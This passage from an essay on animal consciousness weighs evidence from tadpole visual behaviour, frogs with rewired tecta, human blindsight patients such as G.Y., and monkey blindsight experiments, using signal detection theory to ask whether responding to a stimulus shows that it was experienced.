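Normal tadpoles do well on all of these. In *Neurodevelopmental effects of chronic exposure to elevated levels of pro-inflammatory cytokines*, an average of 75% of tadpoles were on the stationary side over 20 trials of the first version, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In the third version, tadpoles avoid 70% to 80% of the dots. Damage to the tectum severely impairs the behaviour, and after a partial injury the behaviour recovers as the tectum does.

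The response is also fairly selective. It is strongest for dots about four millimetres across, roughly the size of a tadpole's head. Brown University (2014) reported that tadpoles fled from approaching dots once the dots looked large enough, but rarely reacted to dots that appeared and stayed still. Small, fast dots trigger a stereotyped C-shaped bend of the body and then a burst of swimming, while large, slow ones tend to produce a more gradual manoeuvre.

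This shows that the tectum does something more complicated than measuring brightness. But a reflex can also be complicated. We can't judge whether experience accompanies a response from the fact that it needs the tectum, unless we already accept a theory that the midbrain produces experience.

### What does following a pattern show?

If the grafted tadpoles really did follow the rotating triangles, they may have been doing so in the same way that normal tadpoles follow drifting stripes, a response that doesn't require a tectum.

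Much of the processing needed to follow a moving pattern may even happen in the eye. According to *Image motion with color contrast suffices to elicit an optokinetic reflex*, some fibres in the tadpole's optic nerve already respond selectively to the direction of movement, and the response to coloured stripes probably originates in the retina. *I spy with my little eye* reports that the eyes follow stripes even in partly dissected tadpoles. Following a pattern can therefore be very weak evidence of conscious seeing, even when it is good evidence of image-forming vision.

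Having only one eye would not necessarily stop a grafted tadpole from passing. For his doctoral thesis, Michael Forsthofer removed the tissue that would have become one of a tadpole's eyes. When the remaining eye had nearly normal connections to the brain, the animal responded to stripes moving in either direction. A grafted eye's connections are far from normal, though, so if grafted tadpoles can follow a pattern, that is biologically surprising, whatever it implies about experience.

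A tadpole could also pass the 2017 test without detecting which way the triangles moved. They moved at about a tadpole's own speed, so a tadpole swimming with them would have a fairly steady view, while one swimming against them would see them pass at about twice its own speed, and the light reaching its eye would flicker. If flicker made a tadpole more likely to turn round, it would spend most of its time swimming with the triangles, just as a tadpole that slows down in green spends more time in green. A single light receptor could be enough to detect the flicker.

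This is speculative, but it would be easy to test. If the pattern moved at a quarter of the tadpole's swimming speed, the triangles would pass at three quarters of that speed when the tadpole swam with the pattern and five quarters when it swam against it. A tadpole relying on flicker should then follow the pattern much less reliably, while one that detects direction might still follow it.

### Acuity, vibration and memory

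The acuity test is a better way to find out whether an animal forms images. A tadpole swims above a pattern of light and dark bars. The bars stay still for a long period, then swap places rapidly for four seconds, and a tadpole that notices starts to swim erratically. The total light stays the same, so an animal that can measure only overall brightness should not react.

Researchers vary the width of the bars, in one experiment from about 1.7 millimetres down to 0.3. The reaction gets weaker as the bars get narrower, and so does the electrical response of neurons in the tectum. Tadpoles also get better at the test between stages 46 and 49, as the tectum matures. Tadpoles with tail eyes could take this test without training. It would be more informative than the test with triangles, but it would still measure only how finely the animal resolves a pattern.

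Another test combines sight with vibration. The experimenter shows a stage 49 tadpole faint flickering stripes and plays clicks that gently shake the dish. Each is too weak to change the tadpole's behaviour alone, but together they change its speed. Most tadpoles respond most strongly when the stripes and the click coincide, though some do so when the two are half a second apart. At a gap of a quarter of a second, tadpoles tend to slow down.

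This may happen because two weak signals reach the same neurons and together have an effect that neither has alone. That explanation is simpler than supposing that the tadpole perceives a single event with a sight and a feel. *Multisensory integration in the developing tectum* describes studying the process in a whole brain removed from the tadpole. Trains of electrical pulses from two electrodes replace the stripe and click, with one electrode stimulating the visual pathway and the other stimulating the pathway for touch and water movement.

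The Y-maze test is meant to measure working memory, the ability to hold recent information in mind and use it. It comes from a single study of a related species, *Xenopus tropicalis*, and Hayes and colleagues say it needs independent replication. A tadpole explores a small maze with three identical arms for an hour, without reward or punishment. The experimenters record each turn as left or right and look at every run of four turns. There are 16 possible runs, so the two that alternate perfectly (left-right-left-right and right-left-right-left) should make up 12.5% by chance. In zebrafish, mice and humans they make up about 25% to 30%, and normal tadpoles favoured them too. Tadpoles with an edited version of the gene *gria1*, which affects signalling between neurons, made as many turns but alternated less.

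Alternating suggests that a tadpole's last turn affects its next one. The tadpole might remember which arms it has just visited, or it might have a much simpler tendency to turn left after turning right. The maze also doesn't test vision, since the arms are identical and a tadpole might find its way by touch.

Individual tadpoles may also have lasting preferences. In *Individual Xenopus Tadpoles Display Distinct and Consistent Visual Preferences*, Barrus, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested each tadpole alone for 15 minutes and again the next day. They gave 19 tadpoles a choice between light and dark, and 23 a choice between green and white. Tadpoles in the first group spent from 15% to 94% of their time in the light quarter, and those in the second spent from 11% to 100% in the green quarter. Tadpoles with strong preferences on the first day tended to have strong preferences on the second.

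Hunt and colleagues had found much less variation, with all ten tracked tadpoles within 19 percentage points of their group's average. But those tadpoles swam in groups, which may have made their behaviour more alike. In the newer experiment, the light or green quarter was in the same part of the dish on both days, so a tadpole that habitually lingered there would appear to have a stable colour preference. Moving the quarter on the second day would have distinguished a preference for the colour from a preference for the place.

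Colour or brightness probably matters, because changing serotonin signalling changed the preference for light in most animals. Barrus and colleagues suspect that individuals differ in their natural serotonin activity, but their direct test was inconclusive. If they are right, a tadpole could have its own consistent preference for light, much as one thermostat is set higher than another. Such individual differences are compatible with experience but do not require it.

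### Ingle's rewired frogs

It is hard to say whether a tadpole without a tectum can see, because it follows stripes and slows down in green but is bad at avoiding a dot. An experiment on frogs shows the same difficulty more clearly, because the frogs kept both abilities but one no longer worked correctly.

For *Two Visual Systems in the Frog* (1973), David Ingle removed the tectum from one side of the frog's brain. Suppose it was the right tectum, which normally receives fibres from the left eye. Frogs can regrow these fibres after an injury, and with their usual target gone, the fibres grew into the left tectum, which normally deals with the right eye and the right-hand side of the world. When food moved on the frog's left, it activated the part of the left tectum that normally corresponds to the matching place on the right, so the frog turned right to catch it. Its reactions to threats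 were also mirror-reversed.

Yet the same frogs located stationary barriers correctly. Ingle concluded that the tectum and the thalamus, a part of the diencephalon that also processes visual signals, can guide behaviour independently of each other.

Such a frog snaps to the right, which suggests that it sees the worm there. But an obstacle on the left, detected with the same eye, appears to the frog to be on the left, if it appears to the frog at all. Ingle's result counts against the idea that an animal consults one inner picture of its surroundings for everything it does, since an error introduced into one pathway did not spread to the other.

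It does not refute the idea completely. The two pathways handled different objects, so the frog could have had a single experience of a scene with the barrier in the right place and the worm in the wrong one. It would have moved the same way if it had experienced the barrier and snapped at the worm unconsciously, or the reverse, or if it had had no visual experience at all.

Whether "the frog sees" something depends on which behaviour is meant. Snapping tests one pathway, and a frog that fails to snap may still be able to steer around a wall. Similarly, a tadpole with an eye on its tail might detect colour well enough to avoid a shock but be unable to dodge a dot. If only some of this processing is conscious, finding out which part would require a measure of experience separate from the snap and the detour, such as a human patient's report of where the worm seemed to be.

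## What does blindsight in people show about responding without seeing?

People, unlike frogs, can say whether they saw a stimulus they responded to. People with blindsight, which follows damage to the primary visual cortex (V1), deny seeing stimuli that they can locate or identify far more often than chance would allow. Most researchers regard this as vision without experience, so it is the standard human example in arguments that an animal could respond to light without seeing it. A few critics think that the patients do see something, very poorly, and are too cautious to say so.

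### D.B. and G.Y.

V1 on each side of the brain processes the opposite half of the visual field, so a person who loses it on one side goes blind on the other. D.B., the first patient the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz studied, had damage on the right and reported seeing nothing on his left. G.Y. lost nearly all of his left V1 after a traffic accident when he was eight, and on his right he has normal vision only within about three degrees of the centre of his gaze. The philosopher Ian Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), quotes him as saying that as a boy he "literally used to walk into lamp-posts".

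When made to guess, D.B. could tell apart lines of different orientations, and X's from O's. G.Y. could say which way a target was moving, in some conditions almost without error. In *Blindsight revisited*, Weiskrantz (1996) reports that G.Y. could also copy the path of a moving target with his hand, anywhere in the blind half of his visual field, while a monitor confirmed that his eyes stayed still. Patients who can do this typically insist that they are "just guessing".

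Some of these abilities are more modest than they sound. D.B. could not distinguish a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides, or tell other shapes apart when their lines had matching orientations, so he had probably been comparing lines rather than shapes. G.Y. could name a patch as red or green almost perfectly, but he did no better than chance if the patch appeared while his eyes were closed or if the experimenters uncovered it slowly, so he seems to have needed a sudden change.

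Weiskrantz studied animals before he studied these patients. A monkey can't say what it sees, so researchers train it to choose between alternatives and reward the right choice. *Roots of blindsight* (2004) describes the forced-choice tests on people, which began in the 1970s, as parallel to the animal studies. In the usual clinical examination, patients say when they see a light, and by that test D.B. and G.Y. were blind.

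Critics suspected that light had strayed into the sighted half of the patients' visual field, that their eyes had moved, or that small islands of V1 had survived. Weiskrantz answers the stray-light objection with a control that uses the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, which has no receptors. Patients could not detect a light that fell on that spot, though they could detect the same light in the blind field around it. Surviving islands of V1 may explain some cases, but brain scans and fine-grained testing found none in G.Y.'s blind field. The evidence from D.B. is less secure, because metal clips in his brain prevent anyone from mapping the damage, and he seems to have recovered some sight since.

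Vision can survive the loss of V1 because the primate eye sends fibres to ten places in the brain. Some of these fibres lead to the superior colliculus, the counterpart of the tadpole's tectum. *Phenomenal consciousness* (2025) describes this route as having evolved from the visual system of fishes, frogs and reptiles. Even so, Weiskrantz wrote in 1996 that only a minority of patients with damage to V1 had shown blindsight when tested.

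### How caution can look like blindness

Activity in the visual system varies from moment to moment, even when there is nothing to see. A stimulus tends to raise it, but activity is sometimes higher on a trial with no stimulus than on a trial with a faint one. Someone who has to say whether a stimulus appeared therefore needs a cut-off, and answers yes only when activity is above it.

Signal detection theory distinguishes between a person's ability to tell a stimulus from a blank (sensitivity, d′) and their cut-off for saying yes (the criterion, c). Researchers calculate both from the share of stimulus trials on which the person says yes (hits) and the share of blank trials on which they do (false alarms).

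- d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)
- c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0. A c of 0 means the person has no bias, and a positive c means they tend to answer "no".

Suppose someone says yes on 30% of stimulus trials and 5% of blank trials, and so denies seeing most of the stimuli. Since z(30%) is −0.52 and z(5%) is −1.64, d′ is about 1.12 and c is about 1.08.

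Suppose each trial has two intervals, only one of which contains the stimulus, and the person must say which. They can pick whichever interval produced more activity, so the cut-off no longer matters. The theory predicts a score of Φ(d′/√2), where Φ turns a distance back into a proportion. The √2 is needed because the person is comparing two noisy signals. For a d′ of 1.12, the prediction is 79% correct.

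The table gives predictions for three people with the same sensitivity. The third has the criterion that Azzopardi and Cowey measured in G.Y. (*Blindsight and visual awareness*, 1998).

| Criterion | Says yes to a stimulus | Says yes to a blank | Correct in forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no bias) | 71% | 29% | 79% |
| 1.08 | 30% | 5% | 79% |
| 1.87 (G.Y.'s) | 10% | 1% | 79% |

Someone with G.Y.'s criterion would deny nine stimuli out of ten and still guess well, even without a second, unconscious kind of vision.

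Comparing percentages has misled experimenters. Lloyd, Abrahamyan and Harris (2013), in *Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight*, used a magnetic pulse to briefly disrupt the visual cortex of healthy volunteers just after a faint tilted bar appeared. The volunteers first said whether they had seen a bar and then which way it tilted. Their answers had the pattern that earlier researchers had called blindsight, but in all three experiments the difference between how well they detected the bar and how well they judged its tilt disappeared when Lloyd and colleagues compared d′ instead.

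### Is blindsight just poor sight?

Phillips thinks a single conscious signal underlies everything blindsight patients can deliberately do with a stimulus in the blind field, and that they deny seeing the stimulus because the signal is weak and unlike anything in the intact half of their visual field. If he is right, they should report seeing the stimulus more often when something relaxes their criterion for saying they saw it.

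There is some evidence that people with blindsight can be aware of things they don't report seeing. Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth flashed a bright white light at various points in the blind field of G.Y., a man with blindsight. When they asked him to press a button if he *saw* something, he hardly ever pressed it, but when they asked him to press it if he was *aware* of something, he responded over large parts of the same field.

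Offering more than two answers can have a similar effect. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) studied a patient, G.R., who seemed to have blindsight when she could answer only yes or no. When she rated her experience on a four-point scale from none to clear, she did better than chance only when she reported some experience, however vague. Another patient, S.L., turned out to have been counting weak experiences as guesses.

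G.Y.'s descriptions also fit Phillips's account. He has compared a moving stimulus to a black shadow on a black background, and to a mouse under a blanket. He once suggested that his awareness score for faint stimuli should be minus one or minus two, which makes little sense if "unaware" means having no experience at all. But G.Y. has taken part in studies since early adulthood and reads the literature about himself, so experimenters' expectations may have influenced what he says, in either direction.

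Matthias Michel and the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau disagree with Phillips. In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, they accept that patients are aware of some stimuli, particularly fast and high-contrast ones, but deny that this awareness explains what patients can do. If G.Y. knows only that *something* happened, he can't use that knowledge to tell whether it moved up or down. Patients may also learn to notice side effects of a stimulus, such as a twitch of the eyes, and report being "aware" because of them. S.L.'s results are awkward for Phillips, because she was at chance in four of five tasks yet reported awareness on more than half the trials.

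A vague impression could explain success on some tasks better than on others. G.Y. said he told red from green because red gave him a stronger feeling, while D.B. said green gave him the stronger feeling. A feeling that varies only in strength is enough to choose between two colours, or to say which of two intervals contained a flash. It is harder to see how it could reveal a direction of movement. In one of Weiskrantz's experiments, G.Y. had two keys for reporting the direction and two more for reporting whether he had any experience at all. When a small spot moved slowly or had low contrast, he denied any experience but still got the direction right. This is better evidence for unconscious vision than the colour results, though Phillips can reply that G.Y. was applying a strict criterion even to "any experience at all".

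### G.Y.'s sensitivity in different tasks

A strict criterion makes a person say yes less often, but it should not change d′, the measure of sensitivity. Azzopardi and Cowey therefore measured G.Y.'s d′ in both a yes-no task and a two-interval forced-choice task. In theory, d′ should be √2 times as high in the forced-choice task, because the person can use two intervals instead of one.

For moving targets in the blind field, the two measurements agreed as the theory predicts, so caution could explain the whole discrepancy between what G.Y. said and what he could do. For stationary targets, his forced-choice sensitivity was too high to match his yes-no sensitivity, even after allowing for the factor of √2. People with normal vision showed no such gap. *Transcranial Focused Ultrasound for Identifying the Neural Substrate of Conscious Perception* (2025) still treats this mismatch as one of two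 main signatures of blindsight.

Phillips replies with a point he takes from Azzopardi and Cowey themselves. The calculation of d′ assumes that the criterion stays constant. If it varies from trial to trial, hits and false alarms both become more random, and yes-no sensitivity looks worse than it is. Forced choice is unaffected. If a person's true d′ is 1.5 and their criterion varies as much as the sensory activity does, their d′ in the yes-no task would be about 1.06. G.Y. showed some sign of this, as his answers to certain stimuli depended on the answers he had just given.

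Michel and Lau disagree with Phillips about why the criterion would wander for stationary targets but not for moving ones. They suggest that G.Y. sometimes experiences movement and can use that experience to keep his criterion stable, whereas a stationary target gives him nothing to base it on. Phillips argues that a stable criterion takes practice, and that patients get little practice with a blind field they ignore in daily life. Michel and Lau reply that this should apply to movement too, unless patients make more use of movement in the blind field than of stationary things, and there is no evidence that they do. Their account seems to fit the difference better, but it is still a guess about what G.Y. experiences, and one patient's results can't support very much. The √2 rule also fails for some stimuli in people with normal vision.

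### When both halves score the same

Michel and Lau put more weight on an experiment of 2011 in which Persaud and colleagues, Lau among them, compared G.Y.'s good half with his blind half. He had to say whether a patch of vertical stripes was above or below a patch of horizontal ones. By making the patches much fainter on the good side, the experimenters brought his scores to about the same level. Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, give the figures:

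| | Good half | Blind half |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 76% | 79% |
| Trials on which he reported seeing the stimuli | 43% | 3% |
| Correlation between betting and being right | 0.52 | 0.30 |

The last row comes from blocks in which G.Y. could either stake money on his answer or take a fifty-fifty gamble. He was worse at knowing which of his answers were right in the blind half, but he was not generally less confident there, since he staked money about equally often on the two sides.

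Boredom or general caution is an unlikely explanation, since the same man reported awareness so differently on the two sides within one experiment. But the result doesn't rule out Phillips's view. Two people can be equally good at telling whether a traffic light means stop, one by its colour and the other by its position, and their experiences will differ. G.Y. might likewise have had a clear if faint view of the stripes on one side and an odd impression on the other, and set a different criterion for each. The betting is also flawed as a test, because G.Y. was right more than three quarters of the time, so his best strategy was to stake money on every answer, whatever he knew about particular trials. The correlation of 0.30, though lower than 0.52, is still higher than we would expect from someone with no idea when he was right.

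Thorat and Chopra count this as their main evidence that awareness improves people's judgement of their own answers, though they acknowledge that it is mainly one study. They are more sceptical about an experiment in which G.Y. had to name the place where a patch had *not* appeared. On his blind side, he tended to name the place where it had. That looks like an unconscious influence he could not override, but he may just have had less information, because his underlying accuracy was only 64% on the blind side, compared with 95% on the good side.

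### Can measurement settle it?

If a stimulus causes activity below the level at which G.Y. would say yes, he may have experienced it faintly or not at all. Signal detection theory cannot distinguish these possibilities, because d′ and c describe only his answers.

Michel and Lau propose that people have a response criterion, which they can move at will, and a separate perceptual criterion, below which sensory activity produces no experience. They note that neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is present, yet people don't constantly have faint experiences of elephants. An injury might weaken signals from the blind field without changing the perceptual criterion, so that most of those signals fall below it. Ko and Lau had already suggested, in *A detection theoretic explanation of blindsight suggests a link between conscious perception and metacognition* (2012),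 that patients fail to update their criterion after the injury.

Phillips objects that an explanation with one criterion is simpler than one with two, and that changing a word in the instructions is more likely to alter how people answer than what they see. Michel and Lau reply that some illusions change what people see but appear in the data as shifts of criterion. A shift in the measured criterion, c, can therefore reflect a change in experience or a change in willingness to report it, and the value of c alone doesn't show which has occurred.

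The disagreement also affects what counts as a fair comparison. Experimenters match performance between two conditions so that any remaining difference is due to consciousness and not to a stronger signal. *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, a post on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's blog, compares this to studying the effects of height while holding bone length constant. If a stronger signal is part of being conscious of something, matching removes the thing under study. Michel and Lau cite blindsight to show that signal strength and consciousness can vary independently, but that will not persuade anyone who doubts that blindsight is unconscious.

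### Evidence from more patients

In *Generalisation of training-induced recovery in occipital stroke*, Willis, Starling and colleagues (2026) tested 17 people with damage to V1 before and after at least six months of practice at judging movement in the blind field. A patch of drifting stripes appeared in one of two intervals, and the participants said which one and whether they had been aware of anything.

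For the high-contrast patches, the median participant was right 80% of the time before training but reported awareness on only 20% of trials. After training, these figures rose to 95% and 45%. Participants who scored higher tended to report more awareness (a correlation of 0.79), and those whose scores improved most tended to have the largest gains in awareness.

Phillips's theory predicts such a correlation, because in it one signal drives both. However, a person who was right whenever they were aware of something, and guessed on the other 80% of trials, would score about 60%. The typical participant did much better than that, so people often detected the stimulus without reporting awareness of it. Every trial contained a stimulus, so the experiment could not measure how often people would report awareness when nothing was there. Without that false alarm rate, it cannot distinguish people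 who were unaware from people who were cautious about saying they were aware.

*Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, a 2025 study of eight patients, found that all of them at least occasionally reported vision or some other sensation from the blind field, and four did so on more than a tenth of trials. A complete absence of experience may be rarer than the textbook description suggests. People with intact brains also under-report. In the five experiments of *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025), people who said they had not noticed an unexpected object were still, as a group, somewhat sensitive to its location, colour and shape.

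*Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* (2026) leans towards Phillips's reading but does not deny that blindsight is possible. *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* argues that many procedures use criteria for unconscious perception so strict that they would miss real cases. Patients' caution in reporting what they see probably explains much of what researchers have called blindsight. G.Y.'s results with stationary and slow-moving stimuli are the hardest to explain this way, so there is a reasonable case that he made some discriminations without experiencing the stimuli.

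### What the argument about animals needs

The argument from blindsight to animals is that some people's behaviour depends on visual information they do not experience, so a tadpole's might too.

One genuine case is enough to show that a person can respond to a stimulus without experiencing it. Patients may be aware of some things in the blind field, and most of them could turn out to have poor but conscious vision there. But the argument shows only that responding without experience is possible. Even if G.Y. has no experience of a slowly moving spot, that is not evidence that a tadpole has no experience of red light.

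If Phillips is right about every patient, the argument loses its best-known example. Masked pictures shown to people with intact brains could replace it, but these people may also be cautious about saying they saw something. Reflexes are less open to this objection, because Phillips restricts his claim to deliberate choices and explicitly excludes eye reflexes, and Weiskrantz describes patients whose pupils react to patterns in the blind field. A tadpole that follows stripes could therefore still be doing so without experience. It is less clear whether a tadpole could learn to avoid red without experience, because learned avoidance is more flexible than a pupil reflex and tadpoles may or may not make deliberate choices.

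If his view is right, blindsight patients have visual experience without a working V1, so the lack of a V1 is not a good reason to deny experience to a tadpole. Lamme's suggestion that some animals might go through life like these patients is worrying only if the patients lack visual experience. But a tectum may still not be enough for experience. The patients have most of a human cortex, and their remaining vision might be conscious because of it.

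The comparison is indirect whichever side is right. G.Y.'s brain developed with a V1, lost it, and then reorganised over decades. Damage of this kind also kills many cells in the retina. An uninjured tadpole has the normal visual system for its species. Tadpoles with eyes on their tails do not, but they never had a visual cortex to lose.

The patients also seldom use their blind field unless someone prompts them, which many researchers take as a sign that vision there is unconscious. A tadpole leaves the red half without being prompted, so by that reasoning it resembles a sighted person more than it resembles G.Y. I think this is weak evidence that the tadpole has experience, because the patients may neglect their blind field simply because they can rely on the sighted one and don't reach for things they don't believe are there. Not all patients need prompting, either. Some detect stimuli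 just as well without a cue, and T.N., who lost V1 on both sides, walked down a corridor full of obstacles unaided.

A more basic difference is that the tadpole's colour test has no equivalent to asking G.Y. whether he had seen anything, the question that made his case interesting. The test measures only whether the animal can tell two lights apart, like the forced-choice half of a blindsight experiment.

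## How was blindsight tested in monkeys, and could the test be given to a tadpole?

Monkeys can't say what they see, so researchers who study their vision have had to find other ways to learn this. An early and famous case was Helen, a monkey without a V1 whom the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey described in 1974. *Blindsight in Monkeys, Lost and (perhaps) Found* (Allen-Hermanson, 2010) quotes Humphrey's later remark that anyone who watched Helen find her way around would have thought her vision almost normal, and that in his view they would have been right. But her movements showed only what she could do with light, and everything Humphrey observed was consistent with blindsight. To test for blindsight, an experimenter also needs to give the monkey a way to answer that nothing was there.

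### The "blank" response

In 1995 Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig published an experiment that gave monkeys such an answer. Their macaques had lost V1 on one side of the brain, so each animal, like G.Y., had a normal half and an affected half of the visual field. Allen-Hermanson describes two tasks:

1. The monkey touches a square in the middle of a screen to start a trial. A light flashes in one of the four corners, and the monkey gets a reward for touching the place where it appeared.
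2. The monkey starts a trial in the same way, but sometimes no light appears. It then gets a reward for touching a large white square, which stays on the screen throughout, on the monkey's normal side.

In the first task, the monkeys touched the right place more than 90% of the time, even when the light appeared in the affected half. In the second, they responded to flashes in the affected half by touching the white square, as if the trial were blank. Cowey and Stoerig concluded that the monkeys could locate lights they did not consciously see.

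Results from human patients give some support to the "blank" response. *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* (Yoshida and Isa, 2015) reports that patients later did the same task and showed a similar pattern, and that patients can also say whether they saw the light.

Even if the monkeys had blindsight, their behaviour in the second task is odd. As Allen-Hermanson points out, touching the flash would still have earned a reward, and the first task had shown that they could do this without consciously seeing it. He suggests that a conscious judgement that nothing is there may suppress the unconscious reach. This is a guess, but it would help explain why many human patients don't use their blind field unless someone prompts them.

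### Unseen or unnoticed?

Kelly and Mole (2006), in *On The Demonstration of Blindsight in Monkeys*, object that the monkeys may have consciously seen the flashes in the first task and failed to notice them in the second. The rule in the first task is to touch whatever flashes, and the second task adds that the monkey should touch the white square if nothing flashes. Kelly and Mole argue that the longer rule demands more working memory, which narrows the monkey's attention and makes it conscious of less at the edges. People who are busy counting basketball passes can similarly fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit.

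A longer rule may not have this effect. In one experiment that they cite, people who had to remember a hard series of digits while reading names were more easily distracted by pictures of faces. Remembering an extra rule might likewise have made the monkeys more likely to notice a flash at the side. But whatever the rule's effect, the basic objection is that Cowey and Stoerig compared two different situations, and a monkey's awareness may have differed between them.

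Allen-Hermanson accepts that the 1995 experiment does not establish blindsight, but still thinks it is the best explanation. In both humans and macaques, the system that directs visual attention is probably in the parietal cortex, whereas the surgery had damaged V1. People with one kind of parietal damage can recognise an object, but they see only one at a time and cannot point to where it is. The monkeys could point to objects but could not recognise them in the affected half of their visual field. This was true even of fruit and model snakes, although a snake should be especially likely to attract a monkey's attention.

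This is a good reply to the claim that the surgery damaged the monkeys' attention, but Kelly and Mole's argument does not depend on that claim. The surgery may have left the monkeys with weak conscious vision, and a weak signal is easier to miss when a task is more demanding.

Allen-Hermanson also proposes an experiment in which a single touch would answer both questions. Before surgery, a monkey learns to touch a green square if anything appears and a red square if nothing does. It then learns to touch one part of the green square for an X and another for an O. The red square has the same two parts, but during training it doesn't matter which one the monkey touches. After surgery, the experimenter flashes an X in the affected half of the monkey's visual field. A monkey that failed to notice the X should touch the red square and choose between its two parts at random. A monkey with blindsight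 should touch the X part of the red square, reporting that nothing appeared while still identifying the X.

If a monkey has learned to pull a lever when a light flashes, rewarding it for pressing a "no light" button after the same flash will weaken the first habit. The proposed design avoids this problem because the monkey never has to unlearn anything. However, the monkey might not transfer what it learned about the green square to the red one.

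Allen-Hermanson says that a tendency to choose the correct part of the red square would prove blindsight. I think this is too strong, because a cautious monkey with faint conscious vision could show the same tendency. It might have too little evidence to answer "green" but enough to prefer X to O.

### The same targets in both tasks

Yoshida and Isa used a simpler design, with eye movements instead of touches. They trained two Japanese macaques, T and A, and then removed the left V1 of each. In the forced-choice task, a spot appeared in one of two positions and the monkey got juice for looking at it. In the yes-no task, the spot appeared on only some trials, and on the rest the monkey got juice for keeping its gaze still for 700 milliseconds.

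This removed several of the differences between Cowey and Stoerig's tasks. Monkeys did both tasks in the same session, whereas in the earlier work the two had been months apart. There was no white square to attract their attention. Targets on the affected side appeared in separate blocks of trials, so the monkeys had no reason to concentrate on the normal side.

Yoshida and Isa also tested the monkeys with very faint spots in the normal half, to find out whether any hard-to-see target would produce the same pattern. The table shows how often the monkeys looked at the spot when there was one.

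| | Forced choice | Yes-no, predicted | Yes-no, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey T, affected half | 94% | 88% | 51% |
| Monkey T, faint spots in normal half | 83% | 67% | 70% |
| Monkey A, affected half | 92% | 85% | 58% |
| Monkey A, faint spots in normal half | 91% | 82% | 84% |

The prediction assumes that a monkey scoring 94% in forced choice found the spot on 88% of trials and guessed on the other 12%, getting half of those right. Both monkeys fell far short of the prediction in the affected half, but neither did with faint spots in the normal half. Monkey A is the better comparison because its forced-choice scores were almost the same in the two conditions.

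The prediction does not account for the monkeys' criterion for answering yes. Only 30% of the yes-no trials contained a spot, so the monkeys had reason to lean towards "no". Yoshida and Isa therefore varied this proportion to shift the criterion, and used the hits and false alarms to estimate sensitivity separately from bias. After allowing for the usual advantage of forced choice, sensitivity in the affected half was still significantly lower in the yes-no task than in the forced-choice task for both monkeys. For the faint spots, sensitivity did not differ significantly between the tasks.

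This answers much of Kelly and Mole's objection. The yes-no rule was also the more complicated one for the faint spots, but there it did not reduce the monkeys' sensitivity. A complicated rule might still cause trouble only when V1 is damaged, but the same two monkeys could direct their attention to the affected half, which counts against this. In *Informative Cues Facilitate Saccadic Localization in Blindsight Monkeys* (Yoshida, Hafed and Isa, 2017), an arrow in the middle of the screen pointed to the side where the target would then appear in 80% of trials. Both monkeys moved their eyes sooner when the arrow was right, and monkey T could locate slightly fainter targets.

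Phillips's explanation for G.Y.'s results could also apply here, since a criterion that kept shifting only in the affected half would lower yes-no sensitivity there. But he attributes the shifts to lack of practice, and these monkeys each did more than 4,000 trials in the sessions used to measure sensitivity.

A monkey's "no" is also not quite a report because, as Yoshida and Isa point out, the monkey is deciding how to get juice, while a person who answers is describing an experience. Both monkeys detected spots in the affected half better than chance, even in the yes-no task. They may have been guessing without any awareness, or may have had the vague sense of something happening that some patients describe. Yoshida and Isa lean towards no awareness at all, because their spots were stationary and G.Y.'s sensitivity differed between the two tasks only for stationary targets. That inference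 depends on one patient, whose experience is disputed.

### Masks and blank trials

Monkeys with undamaged brains can also locate objects they report as absent. *Monkeys can point to objects they do not report seeing* (2013), a publisher's summary of a study by Lau Andersen and colleagues, describes five rhesus monkeys that learned two tasks with identical stimuli. In one they touched whichever of four places an object had briefly appeared in, and in the other they pressed one of two buttons to report whether an object had appeared. The experimenters then used masking to make the object harder to see, and at some levels of masking the monkeys could still locate objects they reported as absent.

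According to the summary, this cannot establish that monkeys have conscious vision. It may not establish that they have unconscious vision either, since caution about pressing "present" could produce the same pattern. But the method needs no surgery, which is a considerable advantage for adapting it to another species.

A more recent experiment on monkeys with V1 damage shows why both tasks need blank trials or some equivalent. Sepe, Panormita and colleagues (2026), in *Early postlesional visuomotor capacity after V1 damage in the macaque*, tested two macaques three to four weeks after removing part of V1 on one side. In one task, a spot appeared at an unpredictable moment while the monkey looked at a central point elsewhere on the display. In the other, the central point disappeared when the spot appeared, which signalled when the monkey should move its eyes.

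Sepe and colleagues looked at the places where the monkeys had never responded correctly to an unpredictable spot. With the timing cue, the median rate of misses there fell from 89% to 38% in the first monkey and from 91% to 51% in the second. But eye movements that started in the wrong direction rose from 10% to 48% in the first and from 8% to 46% in the second, while correct ones did not increase significantly.

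The task with the timing cue had no blank trials, so it is unclear how many of the extra eye movements were responses to the spot. The disappearance of the central point alone might have prompted many of them. The other task did have blank trials, and both monkeys moved their eyes on about 7% of these after surgery, compared with 3% for one monkey and less than 1% for the other before surgery. They tended to look towards the edges of the blind area even when no spot appeared.

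### Learning from a cue in the blind half

The tadpole colour test measures learning, so it matters whether monkeys can learn from things in the affected half of their visual field. Kato, Zeghbib and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys*. Two monkeys with V1 damage on one side moved their eyes to search for an unmarked area of a blank screen. They had already learned that a bright rectangle meant juice. When a monkey's gaze had rested in the hidden area for 30 milliseconds, the rectangle appeared at the edge of the screen, in either the normal or the affected half of its visual field. If the monkey kept looking at the area for another fifth of a second, it received juice two seconds later.

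The monkeys found the area faster with practice, even when the rectangle was in the affected half. Search times fell significantly in 12 of the 15 such sessions that Kato and colleagues analysed. When the experimenters left out the rectangle but still gave the juice, the monkeys did not learn, so they had been using the rectangle to learn where to look.

While waiting for the juice, the monkeys stopped searching and looked elsewhere if the rectangle had appeared in the normal half, but kept looking in and around the hidden area if it had appeared in the affected half. Kato and colleagues infer that the monkeys were either unaware of the rectangle in the affected half or uncertain about it. Alternatively, a clearly visible rectangle may attract a monkey's gaze, which would interrupt the search whether or not the monkey understood that it was over.

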